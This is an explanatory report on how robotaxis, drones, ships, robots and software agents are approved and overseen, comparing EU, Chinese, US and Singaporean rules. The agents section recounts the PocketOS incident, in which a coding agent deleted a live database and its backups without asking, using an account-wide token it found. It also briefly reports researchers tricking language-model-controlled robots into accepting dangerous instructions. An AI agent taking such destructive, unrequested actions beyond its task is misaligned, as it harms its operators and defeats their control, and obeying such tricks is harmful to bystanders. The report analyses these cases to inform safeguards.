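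The limit is a crude precaution against a fault shared by many cars, because it restricts how many a manufacturer can sell in a year but not how many can be on the same street at once.

After EU approval, a company still needs permission to operate. In Germany, for example, a federal authority must approve the driverless vehicle's operation, and a local authority must approve the streets where it will run. A company expanding from Hamburg to Paris can keep its vehicle approval but must deal with French traffic law and different local officials.

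The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to their own approval law. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it has to take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's duties for high-risk AI can still apply directly to a system outside the car, such as software that a city uses to manage traffic.

The 2026 amendments confirmed the postponement of those direct duties, which now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and traffic management, and on August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Robotaxi developers will have to watch for changes to the vehicle rules instead, because neither date is a deadline for robotaxis.

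### City pilots and national permits in China

China approves robotaxis mainly through its cities. A company typically starts on a few streets with a safety operator in the driver's seat, then moves the operator out of that seat, and later carries passengers with only remote staff. It needs the city's permission at each stage. The city can also limit the streets and the number of cars, so a company can have hundreds of cars in one city and none in another. Shenzhen passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2022, and Beijing and Wuhan had their own laws in force by spring 2025.

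China's national government controls which cars manufacturers may sell. In late 2023, four ministries set up a pilot for Level 3 and 4 vehicles in which a carmaker, a fleet operator and a city apply together. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. Changan's car was allowed to drive itself at up to 50 kilometers per hour in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing. The car from BAIC's Arcfox brand was allowed to drive itself at up to 80 kilometers per hour on certain roads in Beijing. These permits are narrower than the original UN lane-keeping rules because they are limited to specific roads in one city.

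China tightened its rules for supervised cars after a crash in Anhui province in March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance on a highway approached a lane closed for roadworks. The car warned the driver, who took over only seconds before it hit a barrier, and three people died. The next month, the ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver-assistance systems as "autonomous driving" or use customers to test unfinished software, and it tightened control of software updates. That September, it proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, including checks on whether the driver is paying attention, and in early 2026 it published a draft for Levels 3 and 4.

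Chinese authorities can also act against a whole industry at once. After the Wuhan stoppage, they froze new permits and expansion, including for companies whose cars had not failed. This makes sense if the companies share a weakness, such as dependence on a phone network. Otherwise it penalizes careful operators for a rival's mistake. Without a detailed public report on the cause, outsiders can't tell whether the companies shared a weakness.

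### Has prior approval made the cars safer?

| | United States | Britain, once the Act is in force | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The manufacturer; some states also issue permits | National agencies; local authorities must consent to taxi services | A national approval authority, then authorities where the cars will run | The industry ministry for cars on sale; cities for robotaxis |
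| Evidence | The company's own tests, plus permit applications in some states | Safety case, safety management and operator checks | Safety case, audit and tests | Product tests and results from earlier pilot stages |
| When | Mostly after a problem appears | Before service and during it | Before sale, with reports during use | Before each stage |
| Who can stop a fleet | NHTSA, through its defect powers; states that issue permits | The transport secretary | Approval authorities and national or local regulators | City or national authorities |

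The best evidence on driverless safety comes from the United States, the country that requires the least federal approval. That doesn't show that approval is useless, since Waymo is one careful company and California, where it has its largest fleets, does require permits. Arizona requires much less, yet in the IIHS study Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was about as large in Phoenix as in San Francisco. California's permits therefore made no visible difference, but the work Waymo did to get them may have improved its cars in Phoenix too.

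Approval also failed to prevent two of the industry's worst episodes. Cruise had California permits when its car dragged a pedestrian, and Baidu was running an approved service when its fleet stopped in Wuhan. The permits were more useful afterward, because authorities could suspend or freeze them. Approval's main benefit would be preventing crashes by keeping worse cars off the road, but nobody can count the crashes prevented this way.

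The harm from delaying deployment is easier to estimate, though only roughly. If London had 500 robotaxis that each drove as far as Waymo's do now, they would cover about 34 million miles a year. At the American crash rates used earlier for a fleet cap, they would prevent about 44 injury crashes a year if their passengers would otherwise have driven. The benefit would be smaller if London's human drivers crash less often, and it could disappear if most passengers came from the Underground. Approval is also not the only obstacle, since a developer whose software still needs a safety driver could not remove the driver under any law.

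On this evidence, the power to restrict a fleet quickly has worked better than examination before release. Britain's Act provides for both, but the first annual safety report under the Act will cover the 12 months after the first authorization, so the report is unlikely to appear before late 2028.

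## How are drones, ships and robots approved?

Authorities also have to approve drones, ships and robots before anyone knows how often they will hurt people. European aviation authorities score each drone operation for the danger to people below and to aircraft nearby, and require more evidence as the score rises. The United States proposed rules for long-distance drone flights in 2025 but had not finished them by early December 2026. A binding code for autonomous ships is planned for 2032. Robots in homes and hospitals have to meet product rules, but usually no regulator approves the place where they work.

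### How Europe scores a drone flight

European law divides drones into three categories. Small drones that stay low and within the pilot's sight need no authorization. Drones that carry people or very dangerous cargo need certification, as airliners do. Most delivery drones fall into the middle category because they fly beyond the operator's sight, and their operators usually apply for authorization using a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, publishes the method in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Version 2.5 took effect in September 2025, but the decision behind the previous version also remains valid, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026).

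SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, in line with crewed aviation. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million hours where pilots watch out for each other, and one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. A new operator can't demonstrate rates this low by test flying, for the same reason that car developers can't, so SORA uses tables to convert facts about the flight into a list of safety requirements.

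Suppose a pharmacy wants to fly parcels across a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometer. Its drone is 2.5 meters across and can reach 30 meters per second, or 67 mph.

| Step | What the operator does | Result for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the flight, its route and its safety margins | A corridor with a buffer on each side |
| 2 | Scores the danger to people below | Ground class 6 |
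| 3 | Subtracts points for protective measures | Ground class 4 |
| 4 | Scores the chance of meeting crewed aircraft | Air class b |
| 5 | Lowers that score, if possible, by limiting where or when it flies | No change |
| 6 | Plans how to avoid any aircraft that does appear | Basic detection and a rapid descent |
| 7 | Combines the two scores into an assurance level | Level III of VI |
| 8 | Works out how reliably the drone must stay inside its area | Low requirement |
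| 9 | Looks up how strictly it must meet 17 safety objectives | Mostly medium |
| 10 | Compiles the evidence | A safety case for the authority |

The ground class in step 2 depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the most crowded area along the route. Each additional point represents roughly ten times the risk. The same drone would score 4 over small farms and 7 over a dense city center. In step 3, the pharmacy subtracts one point because the drone is too light to break through a roof and most people below are indoors. It subtracts another for a parachute, a reduction it has to support with evidence.

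The air classes run from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d, where they are common. Here the authority's official map puts the route in class b. Each score calls for a minimum assurance level, and the flight has to meet the higher of the two:

| Assurance level | Final ground class that requires it | Air class that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | None |
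| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | None |
| VI | 7 | d |

The pharmacy's ground class of 4 requires level III and its air class of b requires only level II, so the higher level, III, applies to the flight.

Step 8 deals with a drone that flies away. The operator considers everywhere the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which here means anywhere within 5.4 kilometers. The operator can meet the lowest containment requirement if no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometer of the flight area. It would need a stronger containment system, or a different schedule, when a large stadium near the route was full.

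The 17 objectives in step 9 cover matters such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. For a low requirement, the operator usually only has to declare that it complies. For a medium one, it generally has to provide evidence, and for a high one, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. At level III, the pharmacy has one high requirement (for its operating procedures), nine medium and six low, and it doesn't have to show compliance with the remaining objective.

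Without the parachute, the flight would be in ground class 5 and at level IV, where EASA itself has to verify the drone's design and every objective is medium or high. With it, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design. This gives the pharmacy a strong incentive to fit a parachute, and the authority an equally strong reason to check the evidence that it works.

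The bands in SORA's tables are wide, so a suburb with 600 people per square kilometer gets the same score as one with 4,900. The targets are also set per flight hour, so they don't become stricter as a fleet grows. A company with 1,000 drones each flying six hours a day would log about 2.2 million hours a year and could kill two people in that time while staying just within the target.

SORA also deals only briefly with faults that many drones share. EASA recommends looking for them when drones fly in formation, as in a light show, and leaves collisions between drones to a future version. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flying one behind the other hit the same construction crane in Arizona. Someone assessing each flight separately could easily miss that the second drone was likely to repeat the first one's error.

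### From the pilot to the company

In the United States, a commercial drone pilot generally has to keep the aircraft in sight or get a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace individual waivers with standing rules for flights beyond visual line of sight, mostly below 400 feet. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that a delivery company could get a permit to operate up to 100 active drones, each weighing up to 55 pounds, outside the most crowded areas. A company that exceeded those limits would need a certificate, which requires closer FAA oversight, a formal safety management system and an approved training program.

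The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of going through traditional aircraft certification. That resembles self-certification for cars, except that the FAA would also have to approve the operator and the area where the drone flies.

The rule would make the company, rather than an individual pilot, mainly responsible for safety. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says each company would need an operations supervisor in charge of overall safety and flight coordinators who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. Industry groups complained that coordinators could give only high-level commands, not fly a drone by hand, according to DLA Piper (2025). But research on human supervisors suggests that a coordinator watching several drones would probably be bad at taking over suddenly. Putting responsibility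 on the company also makes it harder to blame a junior employee for a poor design.

Operators would have to report losses of control, unplanned landings and any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage. They would also report each drone's total flight hours. The FAA could therefore calculate each company's accident rate, which NHTSA can't do for robotaxis.

The main dispute is over who must give way. Drones would yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, but in many places a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to yield to the drone. Drones would need to detect aircraft that don't broadcast only in the busiest airspace or over the densest cities. A pilot may be unable to give way, because a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit.

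*Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that population density is a poor guide to midair collision risk. A crop duster may fly low over an almost empty county, where the proposed rule would not require a drone to detect it. SORA handles this better because it scores ground and air risk separately, although its air score partly depends on whether the land below is urban.

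The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). An executive order had called for a final rule by April 2026, and Congress set a deadline of December 7. The rule had been under White House review since July 10 and was still there on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

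### A ship still needs a master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who is on board | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew | The crew, with some automated tasks |
| 2 | Crew | People elsewhere, though the crew can take over |
| 3 | Nobody | People elsewhere |
| 4 | Nobody needed to run the ship | The ship's own system |

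Unlike the SAE levels for cars, this scale combines where the crew is with who makes the decisions. A degree 3 ship may have no autonomy if someone ashore steers it throughout. A ship may also change degree during a voyage, for example by taking on a crew near a harbor.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships sets goals for functions such as navigation, communications and firefighting, and leaves designers to show how they will meet them. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, decides whether the evidence is good enough. In 2023, an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. More than one person may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time.

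This gives port officials and other captains an identifiable person to deal with. But the master may still be unable to prevent an accident, because a satellite link can fail and someone ashore can't smell smoke or repair a pump. The experimental *Mayflower Autonomous Ship* turned back from its first attempt to cross the Atlantic in 2021 after a mechanical fault. On its second attempt, electrical problems forced it to divert to the Azores and later to Canada. A crew member might have fixed these faults at sea.

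The collision rules are also hard to apply to autonomous ships. They require a lookout "by sight and hearing" and refer to the ordinary practice of seamen, which leaves much to a sailor's judgment. Developers therefore have to turn that practice into software requirements, just as robotaxi developers have to interpret what a careful driver would do.

In June 2025, the IMO's safety committee agreed on a plan to adopt a code for autonomous ships in May 2026 that would be voluntary for flag states, and then collect experience from ships that use it. The committee would start work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The slow schedule is reasonable because there are few autonomous ships to learn from. One of the best known, the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, began commercial service in 2022 on a short coastal route with a crew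 still on board.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Traditionally, a robot arm works behind a fence and its power is cut when someone opens the gate. If people work nearby without a fence, the robot can limit its force so that contact doesn't injure them, or it can slow and stop as they approach.

For the second option, engineers calculate how close a person can safely get before the system must start reacting. Suppose someone walks toward an arm at 1.6 meters per second while the arm moves toward them at 1 meter per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows at a steady rate and stops in another 0.4 seconds. Over those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 meters. The arm covers 0.1 meters before it starts braking and 0.2 meters while braking, or 0.3 meters in total.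 The system must start reacting when the person is at least 1.1 meters away, plus a margin for sensor errors and outstretched arms.

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls if someone cuts its power. If a robot 1.7 meters tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second, or 16 mph. But a robot that stays powered to avoid falling might continue the movement that made someone press the emergency button.

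In December 2024, two Amazon drones fell from roughly 200 feet at a test site in Oregon. Bad sensor readings in light rain had caused their software to register a landing and switch off the motors.

A humanoid could instead kneel or sit before it shuts down, but this takes time and requires working motors, sensors and computers. Those parts need backups, because the robot can't stop safely without them. The International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Eide and Holt listed it as a committee draft in September 2026, so it had more rounds of comments and voting ahead. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. Eide and Holt point out that these standards deal with physical hazards, not with whether a robot recognizes that it should refuse a task.

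### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and covers most robots sold in the EU. For most machines, the manufacturer can still assess its own product and declare that it complies. An independent body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot that learns from experience how to avoid people would be an obvious case. The wording is less clear about a neural network that is trained before sale and doesn't change afterward, and a manufacturer could argue that it isn't self-evolving.

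The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function where relevant, so that a person can remotely receive information, stop the machine or move it to a safe position. Manufacturers must protect safety software from tampering and ensure that the machine records the versions installed. These records could help someone injured by a robot to bring a claim under the new Product Liability Directive.

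Perlo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the overlap between the machinery rules and the AI Act had created confusing requirements, and that existing robot rules were poorly suited to machines that keep learning after sale. The new regulation addresses part of that problem, but it deals with products before sale and doesn't require a public authority to approve a robot's use in a particular hospital corridor or kitchen.

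### Robots at work, and the injuries so far

Warehouses have by far the most mobile robots. Amazon announced its millionth in 2025, although most only carry shelves or packages. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, Digit, works in logistics centers, and its early deployments were in areas closed to people. In hospitals, Diligent Robotics' Moxi carries supplies and samples along corridors that patients also use. 1X Technologies is now shipping NEO, a humanoid for private homes. When 1X opened orders in 2025, it said a remote worker could operate the robot for chores it had not learned, so a stranger might see inside the customer's home.

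No reliable injury rates exist for these newer robots, because no public database combines their accidents with their hours of use. Larry Layne, of the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, but most involved stationary robots that struck a worker. In South Korea in 2023, an industrial robot that handled boxes of peppers grabbed and crushed a man who was inspecting it.

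Robots can also raise injury rates without touching anyone. In 2020, the news organization Reveal reported that serious injuries were about 50 percent more common at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. Reveal attributed the difference to robots bringing items to workers more quickly, so that people had to lift and reach faster. Amazon disputed this interpretation. If Reveal was right, a robot could pass every collision test and still make a workplace more dangerous. Perlo and colleagues cite several other reports of injuries increasing after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

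Most public evidence about humanoid robots consists of videos and allegations. In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI sued the company, alleging that its robots could fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims. Researchers have also tricked robots controlled by language models into accepting dangerous instructions, such as to deliberately collide with people, a vulnerability that a test of normal use would not reveal.

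### A proposal for three layers of approval

Eide and Holt, of the company Wybe Labs, propose a scheme called ARC to fill some of these gaps. They argue that a robot's ability to do a task should not count as permission to do it. For example, if a care home resident asks a robot for insulin, the robot should decline, call a nurse and record the request, even if it can fetch the insulin and hand it over.

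| Layer | What it examines | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Whether the AI model respects physical safety limits | An AI laboratory or a group that runs benchmarks |
| System certification | Whether the whole robot has the abilities its setting requires | An independent review body |
| Site authorization | Whether one robot may do one kind of task at one site | The site operator and a named person |

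The first layer uses ASIMOV, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. On an earlier version, every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30 percent of the safety constraints for a particular robot body. This result shows why testing is necessary, but the models date from 2025, so it doesn't measure how well current ones perform.

Under the third layer, which is the most original, a robot could be allowed to carry meals in one hospital but not to lift patients there, and its record in the hospital would not count toward approval for a private home. Robots that continue to learn on site would get less autonomy. A minor injury or a near miss would automatically suspend a robot's permission, so a manager would not have to decide to stop a useful robot.

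Under Eide and Holt's thresholds, a robot at one middle level of autonomy in a hospital or care home would need at least 400 supervised hours and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours to earn full approval. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. By the same statistics that apply to rare crashes, a robot whose true intervention rate is twice the limit would still pass about 41 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot is within the limit, the operator would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds.

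Longer trials would make the scheme more expensive. Each permission covers one robot and one kind of task, so a company with 20 robots that each do two kinds of task would need 16,000 supervised hours even under the 400-hour requirement. Identical robots at the same site could reasonably share some of the trial evidence, as long as someone checks each robot's sensors and brakes.

ARC is only a proposal, and Wybe Labs wrote the second and third layers, so it could profit if others adopted them. The site operator would help decide whether its own robot is safe enough. The named person could be blamed for a system they can't inspect. A public authority with the power to check records and withdraw permission would make the scheme more credible. Approving a robot for a particular task and place is still a sound idea, and SORA already does something similar for drones.

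### Which settings make approval easier?

| Setting | Control over the space | Speed | People at risk | Outside approval of the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed warehouse area | Strong | Low | Mainly trained staff | Usually none |
| Drone route over a suburb | Partial | High | People below and in other aircraft | Aviation authority |
| Cargo ship on the open sea | Weak | Moderate | Few | Flag state |
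| Hospital corridor | Partial | Low | Patients, visitors and staff | Usually none |
| Private home | Weak | Low | Family, guests and children | None |

Control over the space helps most, because the operator can remove hazards instead of teaching the machine to handle them. In a warehouse, the operator can ban visitors, mark the floor and keep the lighting constant. In 2021, three robots collided in an automated grocery warehouse in London and started a fire that caused serious disruption, but the robots worked on a grid away from the public.

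Low speed gives a machine more time to react and makes its mistakes less harmful. A 150-kilogram hospital robot moving at 1 meter per second has 75 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-ton car at 30 mph has about 180,000. The robot can also stop within half a meter. But low speed doesn't protect a patient from a robot that delivers the wrong medicine, and a slow ship can still do enormous damage because of its mass.

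When there are few bystanders, fewer people can be hurt and their behavior is easier to predict. An employer can train ten warehouse workers to keep clear of a robot, which a drone operator can't do for everyone in a suburb. SORA accounts for bystanders by giving a route over farms a lower ground risk class than one over apartment blocks.

A strong regulator can require accident reports, compare operators and ground a fleet, though it can't make the technical problem simpler. Aviation authorities already had inspectors, investigators and rules for sharing airspace when delivery drones arrived. The delays to Part 108 show that even an experienced regulator can struggle when new and existing users want the same airspace.

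Private homes lack most of these advantages. A home robot moves slowly, but it has to deal with stairs, pets, toddlers and furniture that gets moved, and nobody inspects the home before it arrives. A manufacturer could start with a robot that is light, weak and unable to use a stove, then add abilities as evidence of safety accumulates. But customers will want the robot to lift heavy things and cook, which need the most evidence.

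## Do the same methods work for software agents?

Some of them do. A company can limit what a software agent can access, release it in stages and log its actions, much as a robotaxi company does with its cars. But in the United States and Europe, no authority approves a general-purpose agent before release, and nobody has to publish how much work agents do or how often they cause losses. When an agent makes a mistake, the business using it often bears the cost, even if hundreds of other businesses use the same faulty software.

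### What agents do at work

Software agents write and deploy code, answer customers, update sales records, fill in forms and buy things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Developers advertised 12 for research, 11 for automating business workflows and seven for operating websites and apps. Nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one model could affect many products at once.

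The Singaporean company Dayos uses an agent for its internal IT requests. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, the agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets and other tasks that are easy to reverse. It diagnoses another 30 percent and proposes a repair for an engineer to approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes.

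Large companies report the most use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. These figures are self-reported, so they don't measure how many tasks the agents do.

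Companies may also be growing more cautious about letting agents act alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75 percent of surveyed organizations that deploy agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56 percent. The drop is large for one month, so it may partly reflect differences in who answered.

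### One wrong order in 400 accounts

Suppose 400 cafés use the same purchasing agent, and each needs 40 cartons of oat milk at $3 a carton. One night the supplier changes its listing so that one unit means a case of 12. The agent still orders 40 units, so each café buys 480 cartons for $1,440 instead of 40 for $120. By morning, the cafés have together overspent by $528,000.

| What vehicle regulation relies on | Equivalent for the purchasing agent | Position in late 2026 |
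|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Approved suppliers, products and spending limits | Optional |
| Miles driven | Orders placed and money spent | Companies have the counts but needn't publish them |
| Human benchmark | Wrong orders placed by café staff | No public record |
| Minimal risk condition | New orders on hold, essential deliveries continuing, manager alerted | Varies by product |
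| Crash reports | Reports of wrong orders | No general duty |
| Identifiable operator | The café and the agent's vendor | The supplier may see only an ordinary web browser |

The operating domain is the easiest of these to transfer. If the payment system had refused any order above $240, twice the usual amount, it would have blocked all 400. A written instruction to the agent is weaker, because nothing forces a model to follow it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that place orders or route vehicles. An agent that can use a company credit card anywhere on the web has almost no limit on its operating domain.

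Exposure is harder to count for software agents. A mile is a rough measure of risk, but an agent's "task" could be renaming a file or sending $50,000. Orders are a better unit for this agent. By the zero-event formula, showing that it gets fewer than one in 10,000 orders wrong would take 30,000 orders without an error, or 15 weeks if each café places five a week. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and those orders all used the old listing, so they would be weak evidence of how the agent handles a new one.

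Café staff also order the wrong things, but 400 managers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory study in which AI agents ran a simulated supply chain at lower total cost than human teams. The study provides a useful human benchmark for ordinary performance, but agents with lower average costs could still, on rare occasions, fail very expensively.

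An agent can usually stop more safely than a car, since delaying a milk order for an hour harms nobody. The exception is a task with linked steps. If the agent has canceled the old delivery but not yet placed the new order, stopping leaves the café without milk, so it should first place the new order or restore the old one. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four had no documented stop option, and on some business platforms a customer can only stop every agent at once.

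The vendor also needs a limit on total spending across all its customers. Normal orders would total $48,000 that night. If the vendor's system halted purchases before the total passed twice that amount, it would stop after 66 wrong orders and cut the overspending to about $87,000.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented recent loss happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. When the agent had a problem with its login credentials, it deleted a storage volume holding the company's live database without asking. The resulting disruption lasted 30 hours, according to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus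 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

The database was on servers run by the hosting company Railway. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. The backups also appeared to be gone.

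Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to backups. Tom's Hardware reports that it also planned to reassess how much access its tokens give. These remedies don't depend on a better AI model, and all of them would also protect against a careless employee. An agent limited to predefined tools can still use a permitted one on the wrong database, so being able to undo a deletion remains important. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that Railway's newer connection for agents makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it offers only predefined tools.

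A more recent case is less well documented. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the agent worked unsupervised and had access to the production server.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits from concern about such cases. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period. We therefore can't calculate a failure rate from the count, just as we can't calculate a robotaxi crash rate without mileage.

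### What developers disclose

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers publish much more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. A later index by Staufer and colleagues found the same. It checked eight kinds of safety information for each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items.

| Type of agent | Safety items with no public information |
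|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 66% |
| Browser agents | 60% |
| Chat agents | 44% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The distinction matters because much of the danger comes from an agent's tools and permissions, which can let it do things a chat-only model can't, such as delete a database.

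A missing item doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents and wrote to the companies, but they didn't test the agents. They sought 30 responses but received substantive comments in only four cases. The two indexes also used different selection rules, so comparing them can't establish whether disclosure improved.

### Classifying agents by autonomy

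*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm. At Levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. Responsibility begins to shift toward developers at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 5, the agent works with minimal human involvement, so developers bear more of the liability, possibly without proof of fault.

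Interface argues that liability should follow control over an agent. It bases this on British vehicle law, which protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself. Developers would then have a reason to add approval steps and other controls, because these would keep their products at a lower level of autonomy.

The purchasing agent works overnight without approval, so under this scheme its vendor would probably bear much of the loss. But if users faced no liability at Level 5, a café could turn off every safeguard at no risk to itself. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose and supervise agents carefully. It also notes that under the British Act, the government must authorize a self-driving car before its user gets legal protection, whereas a café using an agent has to rely on what the vendor tells it.

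Autonomy is also a poor measure of potential harm. A fully autonomous agent with a $50 budget is less dangerous than a closely supervised one with an access token for a company's entire account. IMDA avoids this problem by assessing an agent's autonomy separately from the actions it can take. Dai and colleagues propose six measures, including whether an agent can commit its user to a decision, how quickly it acts and how a person can override it.

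### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises organizations to limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, use technical controls and prepare users for their responsibilities.

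For the purchasing agent, this would mean:

- access only to the suppliers and accounts it needs
- its own identity, with a person or department responsible for it
- no more authority than the person who set it up
- human approval before payments and other irreversible actions
- a refusal by default if the approver can't be reached
- continuous monitoring, and a way to take the agent offline

IMDA also prefers limits built into the software over instructions that an agent might ignore. A narrower token would have been one such limit at PocketOS, and could have prevented the deletion if it had not allowed access to the live database.

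Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that the framework is voluntary, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. No government official checks whether a company has followed the framework. It could still matter in court, because judges often consider official guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

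### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

If the oat milk supplier could see that one vendor's agent had placed all 400 orders, it could hold them and call the vendor. Most agents make this difficult. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that let a website recognize them, while six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

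OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its web requests cryptographically. A website can check each signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from that agent. The signature identifies the product but not necessarily the customer using it, so a supplier would also need an account number or similar reference.

Identifiers can also help a website shut out competitors. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser agent shopped on Amazon without identifying itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a user should have the same access as the user. A rule requiring identification would therefore need to address when a site may refuse an agent.

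Activity logs help after something goes wrong. A useful log of the wrong order would record the listing the agent read, the quantity it calculated, the order it sent and the permission it used. The café could then show whether the supplier's listing or the agent's calculation caused the loss. Logs can contain prices, passwords and personal data, so a rule would have to limit who can read them and how long a company keeps them.

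Interface proposes logs and registration for advanced agents, but other businesses still wouldn't learn of a fault unless someone reported it. A reporting rule could copy the American order on robotaxi crashes, with a short deadline for serious losses and monthly reports for smaller ones. Vendors would also have to report how many orders their agents placed, to avoid the gap in the robotaxi data. California already requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but that law concerns catastrophic risks and wouldn't cover incidents like the oat milk order.

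For now, public databases depend heavily on press reports, which contain errors. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was April 24. A mandatory report from the company would also be more likely to include the technical cause.

### Do people read what they approve?

Evidence from phones suggests that many people neither pay attention to permission requests nor understand them. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested during installation. In a separate survey, 3 percent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what such permissions allowed.

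Evidence about agents is newer and less direct. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. It also found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

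People may approve most requests because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they aren't reading the requests. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Both are useful warning signs, but a more direct test would be to insert a few wrong requests that would have no real effect if approved, and count how many the approvers catch.

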